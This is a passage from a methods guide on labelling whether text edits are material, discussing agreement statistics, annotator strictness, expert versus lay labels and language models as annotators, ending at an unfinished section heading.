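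A "cannot tell" option saves annotators from guessing. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) let four annotators answer "I don't know" when labelling whether one statement follows from another. The annotators did so in 331 of their 2,264 answers, or 15%. Researchers who discard these answers risk losing the hardest items. For edits, annotators should also record whether they need more of the document or find the wording unclear, because more context will only help in the first case.

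Written reasons take the most annotator time of any part of the design. Annotators should write them when they choose the label, because a reason written weeks later may be a reconstruction. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked for one sentence per label, and each annotator spent about 26 hours on 500 items, or about three minutes per item.

### Agreement when material edits are rare

Suppose Anna and Ben have now judged 100 edits independently:

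| | Ben: material | Ben: cosmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: material | 3 | 6 |
| Anna: cosmetic | 6 | 85 |

The two annotators agree on 88 of the 100 edits, so their raw agreement is 88%. This figure measures how often two annotators give the same label to an edit from this set. It does not adjust for the fact that most of the edits are cosmetic.

Anna and Ben agree on 88% of the edits, and each calls 9% of them material. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with the agreement expected if they had labeled at random but used each label just as often. That expected agreement is 0.09² + 0.91², or 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.27, which means Anna and Ben achieved about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance.

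Gwet's AC1 models guessing differently. It assumes that annotators guess only on hard edits, that they choose each label with equal probability when they guess, and that hard edits are rare when one label dominates. With two labels, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.164, so AC1 is (0.88 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164), or 0.86. This estimates how well the annotators agree once lucky guesses on hard edits are removed, and it is reliable only if such edits are rare.

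If Anna and Ben had instead agreed on 44 cosmetic and 44 material edits and split the same 12, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.76. Some researchers therefore treat a low kappa on skewed labels as an artefact. However, the skewed set does contain a real problem, which shows up when agreement is calculated for each label separately:

agreement on a label = 2 × edits that both gave the label / (Anna's uses of the label + Ben's uses of it)

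Agreement is 170/182, or 93%, for "cosmetic" edits. It falls to 6/18, or 33%, for "material" edits, compared with 88% in the balanced set, which means that Ben agrees one time in three when Anna calls an edit material.

A divergence detector exists to find material edits, so this 33% should be reported by itself. It is also the F1 between the two annotators, so a detector that judged these edits exactly as Ben does would score 0.33 against Anna's labels. The share of edits counted as material also depends heavily on how the labels are combined. It is 3% if both annotators must label an edit material and 15% if one is enough.

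The figure for the material class comes from only 15 edits, so it is very uncertain. A builder can improve it by having two people label extra edits that are likely to be material and reporting the result separately from the random sample.

### Checking whether rewritten claims keep their meaning

The October 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues has the same kind of skew. They studied whether changes of style affect AI systems that check scientific claims against tables and figures. A language model was told to rewrite the claims without changing the facts, and four co-authors, all language-processing researchers, judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning.

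The researchers drew 80 claims from each of four kinds of rewrite and assigned each claim to two annotators. Some annotators did not finish, so 282 claims received a total of 391 judgments, and only 109 of those claims received two. The agreement figures below use only those 109 claims.

| Rewrite | Judgments that meaning was kept | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive to reviewers | 74.5% | 74.1% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
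| More cautious tone | 78.1% | 66.7% | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| One cautious word added | 84.5% | 84.6% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| One decorative word added | 90.0% | 89.7% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| All | 81.8% | 78.9% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Annotators saw a change of meaning in 18.2% of judgments, even though the rewrites were produced under an explicit instruction to preserve the facts. The true rate for cautious rewrites is probably higher than the table suggests. Before sampling, Wu and colleagues removed the 26% of cautious rewrites that put a hedge such as "roughly" in front of a number or a comparison. Their guideline counts a change from "20%" to "approximately 20%" as a change of meaning. If every rewrite they removed had changed the meaning, the rate for the cautious tone would be about 42%.

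Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to skew and read the AC1 of 0.71 as substantial agreement. Skew explains why the coefficients differ so much, but the published percentages imply that both annotators saw a change in just 7 of the 109 claims, while only one did in another 23. Agreement on the "changed" label was therefore 38%, so the labels are a poor guide to which rewrites changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the annotators agreed that changes were uncommon but not on which claims had changed.

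Much of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the annotators were. One saw a change in 4.7% of claims and another in 32.7%. Annotators averaged about 98 judgments each, so chance is unlikely to produce a range this wide. They judged different claims, but the kind of rewrite can't explain the range either, because the rate of perceived changes was only 25.5% even for persuasive rewrites.

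Suppose these two people judged the same claims, and the strict one flagged every claim that the lenient one did. They would rank the claims in a compatible order and neither would have made a slip, but they would still disagree on 28% of the claims, and their kappa would be only 0.18.

The guideline may have contributed, because its test for undecided annotators conflicts with one of its examples. Under the test, annotators consider whether any evidence could support one version of the claim but not the other, and record a change if so. In the example, "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" count as having the same meaning. But a table in which a method wins nine comparisons out of ten would count against the first wording and not the second. An annotator who relied on the test would therefore record many more changes than one who relied on the examples.

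### Why strictness needs a different remedy

Random errors become less common when more people vote. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of edits, independently of one another, their majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Differences in strictness don't average out in this way. A panel of two strict annotators and one lenient one produces strict majority labels, and replacing one of the strict annotators with a lenient one can make the labels lenient. A larger panel gives more stable results, but they still reflect the typical threshold of the people the builder recruited, which could be too lenient for a bank worried about leaked balances.

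The usual agreement figures barely distinguish the two problems. In the example of 100 edits, Anna and Ben each flagged six edits that the other didn't. If Ben had flagged all 12 of those edits and Anna none, raw agreement, AC1 and agreement on "material" would be the same, and kappa would rise only from 0.27 to 0.30. But Ben would call 15% of the edits material and Anna 3%. Builders should therefore publish each annotator's rate of material labels alongside the coefficients.

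If the rates differ widely between annotators, the builder can add borderline examples to the guideline and have everyone relabel a shared set. Another option is to collect graded labels and apply one cut-off to all of them, though annotators can also differ in how they use a scale. Assigning edits to annotators at random limits how much these differences distort comparisons between groups of edits. If a strict annotator judged the natural edits and a lenient one the constructed edits, the groups' base rates would differ because of the annotators, not the texts.

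### Causes of disagreement

Differences in threshold are one of five common causes of disagreement, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | Example from the bank's clause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ben misreads 60 as 30 | He changes his label when the edit comes up again | More annotators, or a second look |
| Unclear rule | The guideline has no entry for "should" | The written reasons cite different rules | Amend the guideline and relabel the affected edits |
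| Missing context | Annotators don't know whether the bank has voice recognition | "Cannot tell", or reasons that rest on assumptions | Supply the missing information |
| Ambiguous text | "Share" may or may not cover confirming a guess | Each annotator accepts the other's reason | Keep both labels |
| Different thresholds | Both see that the passive edit widens who can verify, but only Anna thinks it matters | One person's rate of material labels is much higher | Fix the cut-off, or collect graded labels |

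Labels alone often don't show why annotators disagreed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 pairs of Quora questions that four annotators rated from −5 to 5 for how closely the two questions paraphrased each other. For the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave scores of −1, −3, 5 and 4. The two annotators who scored it high may have overlooked "craft", or noticed it and thought the questions close enough. The average, 1.25, doesn't reflect any annotator's view. The annotators also wrote short explanations, which are the best evidence of whether a high score came from a misreading or a looser standard.

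Majority labels do not show how common such disagreement is. In Du and colleagues' corpus, at least one of the three annotators dissented on 64% of the edits whose final label was clarity and 79% of those labelled coherence. Agreement also varied by source, with a kappa of 0.43 for Wikipedia, 0.50 for arXiv abstracts and 0.56 for news. Du and colleagues suggest that annotators had to infer an intention from the whole document and needed specialised knowledge for the scientific texts, so missing context probably contributed to the disagreement.

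### Asking annotators to judge the reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed *VariErr NLI* to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. They took 500 pairs of statements from a collection in which earlier annotators had often disagreed. In the first round, four annotators labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral and gave a reason for each label. They could choose more than one label per pair, and wrote 1,933 reasons in total.

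At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who had chosen it still approved of their own reason for it. If two different labels for a pair pass this test, both count as valid.

In one item, the first statement was that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose "neutral" because the first statement gives no maximum price, and all four approved their reasons. Another annotator had chosen "entailment" but gave a reason that only repeated the $5 price. All four rejected that reason, including the annotator who wrote it.

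The fourth label is harder to classify, and it shows that the method's results depend on whose approval counts. An annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected this reason in the second round, while two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is an error under the rule that annotators judge their own reasons, but it would be valid if the majority of the other annotators decided. The annotator was probably right to reject the reason, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum.

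Across the dataset, annotators stood by 89% of their own reasons. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Items still averaged 1.5 labels after the errors were removed, so some variation remained. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the other annotators' approval decided which labels to keep, but part of that increase comes from the procedure itself, which deletes labels that most of the other annotators reject.

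The method has limits. An easily persuaded annotator will withdraw defensible labels, and a stubborn one will keep mistakes. If all four annotators misread a sentence in the same way, they will also approve each other's reasons. The method is also slow, since the second round took each annotator another 15 hours and brought the total to about 20 minutes of work per item.

Anna and Ben's disagreement about the passive edit could go through the same process. If Ben reads Anna's reason and withdraws his label, his label was a mistake. If both stand by their labels and accept each other's reasons, the edit is material on one reasonable reading of the rule and cosmetic on another. The builder can then clarify the rule or keep both labels, but should not call either annotator wrong. To save time, the second round could cover only the edits on which people disagreed, though this would miss mistakes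 that everyone made.

### Agreement in the main corpora

Published coefficients differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends a similar idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha, as He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, explain, also handles missing labels and ordered scales. It is calculated from disagreement:

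alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On an ordered scale, a researcher can count a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller than one between opposite ends. Weber-Genzel and colleagues similarly counted two annotators as partly agreeing when their sets of labels overlapped.

The table also includes *SWiPE* (2023), a collection of Wikipedia pages and their simplified versions.

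| Source | What annotators decided | Coefficient | Agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashefi and colleagues | Surface or content | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 (sentences), 0.92 (phrases) | 5 essays |
| *Re3* | Intention of a sentence edit | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 | All labelled edits |
| *SWiPE* | Type of simplification or other edit | Cohen's kappa | About 0.62 | 329 document pairs |
| Du and colleagues | Six intentions | Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 after relabelling | 4,018 edits |
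| Wu and colleagues | Meaning kept or changed | Fleiss' kappa | 0.25 | 109 claims |

Researchers often look for a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, or accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. *GiesKaNe* (2025), a work on grammatical annotation, quotes a warning that Krippendorff offered the lower threshold very cautiously and later treated 0.8 as the minimum. Alpha exceeds 0.8 only for the phrase labels from Kashefi and colleagues, which come from a small pilot.

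Ranking the corpora by this table would be a mistake. Wu and colleagues' annotators answered the simplest question but had the lowest kappa, partly because so few of the claims they judged had changed. Their sample also lacked the obvious factual changes that a natural revision might include, because the language model was instructed to avoid them.

An overall coefficient can hide weak agreement on particular kinds of edit. In *SWiPE*, annotators agreed more on frequent categories, such as deleting content or splitting a sentence, than on rare ones. Agreement was especially low for the three categories of elaboration, and kappa was only 0.4 even after the researchers merged them. Many elaborations would be material under a truth-conditional rule, so anyone reusing the corpus to build a detector would need the agreement figures for each category to see this weakness.

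### Language models as additional annotators

Language models can label thousands of edits cheaply, but a panel of models from different companies can replace a panel of people only if the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this in May 2026 with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 pairs of statements as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the most common human label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. The number of effective votes follows from the design effect used earlier for edits from the same document, with *k* judges in place of edits and φ as the average correlation:

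effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above about 2.6.

The panel's majority label was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Models from different companies were not much more independent than models from the same one. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

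The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Ambiguous items, where several models can choose the less common human reading without necessarily making an error, therefore don't fully explain the low number. Kohli also found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two similar datasets and on a task of choosing the better of two answers. The nine models are older than the strongest current ones, which may well be more accurate, but higher accuracy wouldn't by itself make their remaining errors independent.

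Kohli tried two ways of weighting the votes, which at best closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. One was the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes without knowing the right answers, and the other gives more weight to accurate judges. As with human strictness, the votes share a bias that no method of combining them can remove.

Human panels appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on drawing ten labels at random from the 100 recorded for each item. This estimate is probably too high for real panels, because random draws remove the effect of each person's habits, and annotators who trained together are likely to share some mistakes.

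He and colleagues propose testing instead whether a model can take one person's place without changing the group's agreement. They replace each human annotator in turn with the model, recalculate alpha on many resampled sets of items, and test whether any difference is small enough to ignore. The model passed on a set of film ratings but not on PolitiFact, a set of statements for fact-checking. Passing is weaker evidence when the annotators hardly agree with one another, because a model can then fit in by disagreeing with them just as often.

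Shared errors create a further problem for testing divergence detectors, because many detectors are also language models. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer differed from the human majority on 9.1% of them. If a builder used such unanimous answers as reference labels, the test would reward detectors that made the same mistakes and penalize those that labeled the items correctly.

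Models can still help decide which items people should check. In Kohli's test, the majority label was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the others, so a builder with little time could send the contested edits to more annotators, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones. Models can also be used to find mistakes in human labels. GPT-4 found the errors in *VariErr NLI* better than specialised error-detection methods did, but not as well as people, so it makes sense to have an annotator recheck the labels it flags rather than change them automatically.

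## What domain expertise changes in the labels

Rechecking a label helps only if the annotator knows enough to see what is wrong with it. A banking lawyer might know that "verified" has a fixed meaning in banking rules, and so notice an edit that most readers would miss. But lawyers cost far more than crowd workers, so a builder needs to know what the extra money buys. Experts might agree with one another more than lay readers do, their labels might differ from lay readers' labels, and their labels might change which detector looks best, but any of these can happen without the others.

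Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging edits. In two studies, experts judged how much the differences between paired texts mattered, but no lay readers judged the same pairs. The studies that do compare experts with lay readers concern political texts, translations and privacy policies. The edit collections described earlier don't provide the missing comparison, because the linguists who relabelled part of IteraTeR saw only the edits that crowd workers had disagreed on, and the people who checked the planted contradictions in CLAUSE were not lawyers.

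### Scientists comparing preprints with published articles

Biomedical researchers often post a paper online as a preprint before a journal has reviewed it. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the published articles, so they were judging natural edits. Four of the researchers worked from copies in which Microsoft Word had highlighted the differences. They ignored changes of style, format or order that left the conclusions alone, and gave every other change a type (such as a new assertion or a weaker effect) and a degree:

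- Degree 1: the change slightly alters, strengthens or softens a main conclusion.
- Degree 2: the change makes a main conclusion a different one.
- Degree 3: a main conclusion now contradicts the earlier version.

Each abstract received the highest degree assigned to any change in it. The table shows the results, including some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Highest degree | COVID-19 abstracts | Other abstracts | All |
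|---|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 21 (24%) | 35 (36%) | 56 (30%) |
| Minor (degree 1) | 51 (59%) | 55 (57%) | 106 (58%) |
| Major (degree 2 or 3) | 15 (17%) | 7 (7%) | 22 (12%) |

Only one abstract contradicted its preprint. The base rate of material edits is 12% if a builder counts only major changes and 70% if the builder also counts minor ones.

The four annotators first worked alone, then discussed their scores. One of them set every final label, taking into account the majority view, the others' comments and the guideline. The article gives no agreement coefficient, but Brierley and colleagues released the annotations from before the final decisions, so somebody else could calculate one. They call their guidelines largely successful but advise later researchers to use fewer categories, train annotators on practice items and measure consistency. The annotators were scientists,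 but the preprints covered many fields, so they probably lacked specialist knowledge of a good share of them.

Brierley and colleagues used the labels to check two measures of how much text had changed, one from a standard Python tool and one from Word's tracked changes. Both measures gave higher values to abstracts with minor changes than to those with none. Only Word's measure clearly separated major changes from minor ones (p = 0.01, against 0.06 for the Python tool). This is weak evidence that Word's measure is the better detector. The p-values are close, only 22 abstracts had major changes, and the annotators worked from Word's highlighting, which may have drawn their attention to the changes that Word displays well.

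Expertise can also be put into a fixed rule. In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020) compared successive versions of 139 studies. They called a change in results important if the estimated effect moved by at least 10% or the p-value crossed 0.05. Results changed in 42 studies, and 29 of those changes were important by this rule.

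Somebody with statistical training has to choose the thresholds, but after that almost anyone can apply them. The thresholds do produce some odd labels at the boundary. Under the rule, a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 is an important change, though few statisticians would draw a different conclusion from it. The rule also doesn't cover wording, and the conclusion in the abstract changed in 33 of the studies.

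### Radiologists comparing reports

Whether a difference between two medical reports matters depends on what it would mean for the patient, which few lay readers can judge. In *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) asked six board-certified radiologists to judge such differences in 200 pairs of reports. Software matched the original report from each of 50 chest X-ray studies with four reports from a large archive, each the highest-scoring on a different automatic measure of similarity.

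The radiologists, who were all co-investigators in the project, didn't know where the reports came from. They counted the errors in each retrieved report relative to the original, in six categories:

- a finding that the original doesn't contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the original doesn't make
- a missing comparison

In every category they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

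In one pair of radiology reports, both describe low lung volumes, but the retrieved report leaves out a remark about crowded airways and blood vessels. A radiologist may well consider the omission harmless because low lung volumes commonly cause such crowding, while a lay reader would see only that a finding had disappeared.

The retrieved texts are real reports about other patients, as *RadRef* (2026) points out, so neither text in a pair is an edit of the other. They are also unusually close matches, because Yu and colleagues wanted pairs similar enough for radiologists to pick out individual errors. The researchers warn that the data may not represent reports that differ a lot from the original.

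The dataset's description gives no agreement coefficient, but anyone with access can calculate one from each radiologist's counts, which are in the data. It would be harder to find out why the radiologists disagreed. *ReEvalMed* (2025) criticises the dataset for recording how many errors each radiologist considered significant but not why.

Radiologists can agree well on a more clearly defined task. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists searched 1,000 single reports for errors and reached a kappa of 0.77. When both found the same error, they nearly always put it in the same category (AC1 of 0.94). The AC1 excludes errors that only one of them found, and neither figure measures agreement on clinical significance.

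Yu and colleagues used their labels to test how closely the four automatic measures matched the radiologists' judgments, to find the kinds of error each measure missed, and to build a combined measure called RadCliQ. Other researchers still use the labels to test new measures. *RadRef* uses two of the six error categories and adds 500 studies, because the original set is small and contains no output from current report generators.

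### Agreement among experts

The most direct comparison of experts with other readers comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated a yes/no labelling task from each of 14 published papers, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled 100 texts per paper. They had no training in the tasks and did not discuss them. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts under the same instructions.

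Another 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one paper, the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. For two of the papers, five political scientists who specialise in the topics labelled the same 20 texts. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label to a text from those two papers.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
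|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |

The specialists agreed with one another exactly as often as the doctoral students did. On the texts that divided the models, agreement was 60%, not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. The samples are small, with 20 texts in each column and only two or three specialists per text, so gaps of a few points aren't meaningful. The texts also come from the two extremes, and agreement on ordinary ones would presumably fall in between.

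Results from two other tasks support the same conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues took instructions and texts from two older projects that had published each original annotator's labels. The original annotators had an average alpha of 0.45 on one task and 0.56 on the other, and the doctoral students reached 0.51 and 0.55.

The experts who judged whether scientific terms had changed in meaning did worse. Their overall kappa, reported earlier, was low, and they agreed even less on the terms that matter most, those labelled as changed. Liu and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed on an average of 19% of these terms. The experts agreed with one another no more than the main annotator agreed with language models, although the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of terms.

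Experts therefore seem more consistent than casual readers on clear cases, but little more consistent on hard ones. That makes sense if hard cases are hard because the rule doesn't settle them. In one of the 14 tasks, the annotators had to decide whether a passage from a parliamentary speech was emotive, and the three students' alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. One difficulty was whether routine thanks and praise counted, which a sentence in the guideline would settle but more knowledge of parliaments would not.

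### A clearer rule compared with a better annotator

Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of such sentences on a task about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote a second guideline with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

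Part of that rise may have come from the students having written the new guideline themselves and seen the texts before. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two guidelines. Alpha was 0.05 among the 10 workers who used the old guideline and 0.36 among the 12 who used the new one. The workers' agreement with the students was only slightly higher with the new guideline, at 66% compared with 60%, and that difference could be chance. These results come from a single task, but the gain in alpha is larger than any gain from subject expertise in the same study.

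Two of the smaller and older language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new, longer guideline. A builder who plans to use cheap models as annotators should test them on the final guideline, not a draft.

The study mainly claims that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as annotators, meaning their labels show the same pattern of agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven tasks with the most agreement, models matched a student's label on 89% of texts when the other two students agreed with each other, and on 66% when they didn't.

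Some features of the design favour this conclusion. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped draft the guidelines, and the students' lack of training probably lowered the human figures, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. But the best models did about as well with guidelines that other researchers had written, so the drafting can't fully explain the result.

Kohli's panel of nine models often made the same mistakes, so two kinds of annotator can have trouble with the same text because they lack the same knowledge. If missing knowledge had been the cause here, the specialists should have agreed on the texts that divided the models. But they disagreed on those texts too, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. This argument applies to only two of the 14 papers, and neither involves the technical vocabulary of a contract.

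### Expert and lay labels compared

Crowd workers gave the same label as a specialist on 68% of the texts that were easy for the models, while two specialists agreed on 93%. The workers might understand these texts differently from specialists, or they might be careless. Their agreement with one another helps show which. If each worker gave the specialist's answer 68% of the time and otherwise erred at random, two workers would agree on about 57% of the texts (0.683² + 0.317²). They actually agreed on 60%. Random errors can therefore account for most of the gap, and there is little sign that the workers shared a different reading of the texts.

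If nine such workers judged each text independently, their majority would match the specialist on about 88% of the texts. Hiring all nine might cost less than hiring one specialist. Hiring better-informed crowd workers seems less promising, because neither education nor political knowledge predicted how well a worker agreed with the students once Nakamura and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks.

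More votes from lay annotators would not correct a label when those annotators share a reading that experts reject, as can happen with legal language. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (Reidenberg et al., 2015) compared how privacy experts, knowledgeable users and crowd workers interpreted the same policies. The groups understood some passages differently, especially those about data sharing, and the experts sometimes disagreed with one another too.

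*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses 138 insurance disputes that Waldon and colleagues had put to 1,338 native English speakers in the United States. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident breaks the driver's satellite navigation system. Participants said whether the policy covered the loss, or that they couldn't decide. The disputes depend on how broadly a word like "accessory" applies, as the "share" edit does. But the participants were lay readers, so their answers don't show where lawyers would differ.

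Purushothama and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace such a panel. They gave 15 models each dispute in nine forms, for instance with "yes or no" changed to "no or yes", or with the question asking whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. Small changes in form could reverse a model's answer, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with the lay readers' answers. This looks much worse than the results from political science, but the models were older, with GPT-4 the only commercial one, and the disputes probably include more borderline cases than an ordinary sample of texts. Until somebody repeats the test with current models, builders who want to know how lay people read a clause should ask them.

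### Whether the difference changes the ranking of detectors

The best evidence that expertise can change a ranking comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), professional translators assessed the output of competing translation systems and ranked the systems differently from the crowd workers who had assessed them before. Anyone who chose a system based on the crowd's labels could have picked one that professionals considered inferior, and the same risk applies to choosing a divergence detector.

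None of the studies described here scored several detectors against both expert and lay labels for the same edits. The radiology data come closest, because they include a count of all errors and a count of only those a specialist considers significant. Of the four automatic measures, BERTScore and RadGraph tracked both counts best. However, radiologists supplied both counts, so this doesn't show how the measures would perform against lay labels.

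How lay labels affect a ranking of detectors should depend on how they differ from expert labels. Random slips by lay annotators add errors unrelated to any particular detector, so they tend to lower every good detector's score without changing the order, at least in a large set. An interpretation that lay annotators share can change the order, because it affects particular types of edit and detectors differ in which types they catch. Suppose lay readers treat "should" as an order and compliance staff treat it as a recommendation. A detector that flags changes from "must" to "should" will then score higher under the staff's labels than under the lay ones, and a detector that ignores modal verbs will score lower.

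### Whose reading should count

Most people bound by an insurance policy or a privacy policy have no legal training, but lawyers write these policies, and judges and regulators enforce them. If lay readers and legal experts disagree about whether an edit is material, the dataset's builder has to choose one group's labels or keep both.

Courts in the United States often give weight to a text's ordinary meaning, which is what an ordinary speaker would take it to mean. Purushothama and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. They also cite a remark by Chief Justice John Roberts that the most useful way to settle such questions would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. On this approach, lawyers are the wrong panel, because the question is how the public understands the word, and legal training may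 get in the way.

The case for having experts label changes is that their reading usually determines what happens. If a court will treat two wordings as equivalent, a customer gains nothing from a warning that they differ. Statutes also define many words in ways an ordinary reader wouldn't guess, and those definitions apply whether or not the customer knows them. Even in a legal system that values the ordinary reading, that reading may not predict the outcome, because a judge also considers other evidence.

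However, people act on what they think a document says. A customer who misreads a new exclusion may go without cover, and an employee who misreads a rule may break it, even if the wording is clear to a lawyer. The company that wrote the text can also afford expert advice, but most of its customers can't. The Supreme Court's test for information given to shareholders combines the two positions, since a judge or jury decides what a reasonable shareholder would consider important.

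Experts shouldn't decide whether an edit is material by imagining what lay readers would think. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson found in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008) that readers of contract language overestimate how many other people share their reading. An expert who is sure that every customer would understand an exclusion may therefore be wrong, and so may a builder who labels edits alone and assumes that others would agree.

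The detector's purpose should determine who labels the edits. A tool that warns customers about changes to their terms needs labels from people like those customers, while one that checks whether a redraft has altered a company's legal duties needs labels from lawyers. If one tool must do both, it is probably safer to call an edit material when either group does. A loss of cover that only a lawyer would spot still costs the customer money, and a change that only lay readers perceive may still alter what they do. This rule raises the base rate of material edits, and each group will consider some of the alarms false.

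Callers never see the bank's clause, though it protects them. Compliance officers wrote it, and the people who build or supervise the assistant have to apply it. If the officers use "should" for recommendations but the people applying the clause read it as an order, the "should" edit is material to the officers and cosmetic to the others. Labels from only one group would hide that the two groups understand the word differently.

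### Finding the edits that need an expert

To find out where expertise matters, a builder can have experts and non-experts label the same pilot set before the main round. Annotators work alone from the same guideline, and the pilot contains enough edits of each type to compare the two groups on that type. Each annotator can also estimate how many people in the other group would choose the same label, which shows whether the experts know when their reading is unusual.

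For each type of edit, the builder then calculates how often two experts agree, how often two lay readers agree, and how often an expert agrees with a lay reader. The table gives invented results for four types.

| Type of edit | Two experts | Two lay readers | One of each | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or date | 96% | 94% | 95% | Use lay labels |
| Defined term | 90% | 62% | 72% | Use experts |
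| Modal verb | 92% | 88% | 55% | Decide whose reading counts |
| Active to passive | 62% | 60% | 61% | Rewrite the rule |

For numbers and dates, experts would add almost nothing. For defined terms, experts agree with each other but lay readers are close to guessing, so the builder can either give those edits to experts or give lay readers the definitions and rerun the pilot. For modal verbs, each group is consistent but the two groups disagree, so the builder has to choose a reading on the grounds discussed above.

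Annotators, including experts, disagree about whether changes to the passive voice are material. Paying for more expert labels would be a mistake, because the guideline is the more likely cause of the disagreement, as it was in the political science task. If experts still disagree after the guideline is rewritten, the builder can keep both labels.

The pilot needs to be large enough to support these decisions. With 40 edits of a type and one pair of annotators, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points. That sample is large enough to recognise the pattern for modal verbs but not to distinguish 90% agreement from 85%.

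Suppose the main set has 2,000 edits, 400 of which involve modal verbs or defined terms, and the builder has chosen the experts' reading of modal verbs. Experts label those 400 and lay readers label the other 1,600. Experts should also label a random 80 of the 1,600 (5%), in case the pilot missed a type of edit on which the groups differ. The experts then judge 480 edits instead of 2,000. If they agree with the lay label on all 80, the true rate of disagreement among the 1,600 could still be about 4%, or some 60 edits.

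Nakamura and colleagues also recommend the cheaper method mentioned earlier, which is to send people the texts on which a panel of language models disagrees. The specialists in their data disagreed on those texts too, so the method should work well for finding gaps in a guideline. It is less suited to finding terms with a special legal meaning. If every model's label relies on the everyday sense of such a term, the labels will match one another and those of the lay readers, and the edit will never reach a lawyer. The builder may still catch it through the random sample, or through a list of defined terms that a lawyer draws up before labelling starts.

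## Scoring detectors against graded and distributional labels

Precision, recall and F1 need a single label for each edit, so a disputed edit that keeps both labels is hard to score. Most builders use the majority label. If all five annotators call one edit material and only three of them call another material, both edits get the same label, and a detector loses as much for missing the second as for missing the first. The alternative is to keep the label distribution (the share of annotators who chose each label) and score a detector by how close it comes to those shares.

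### What happens when more people vote

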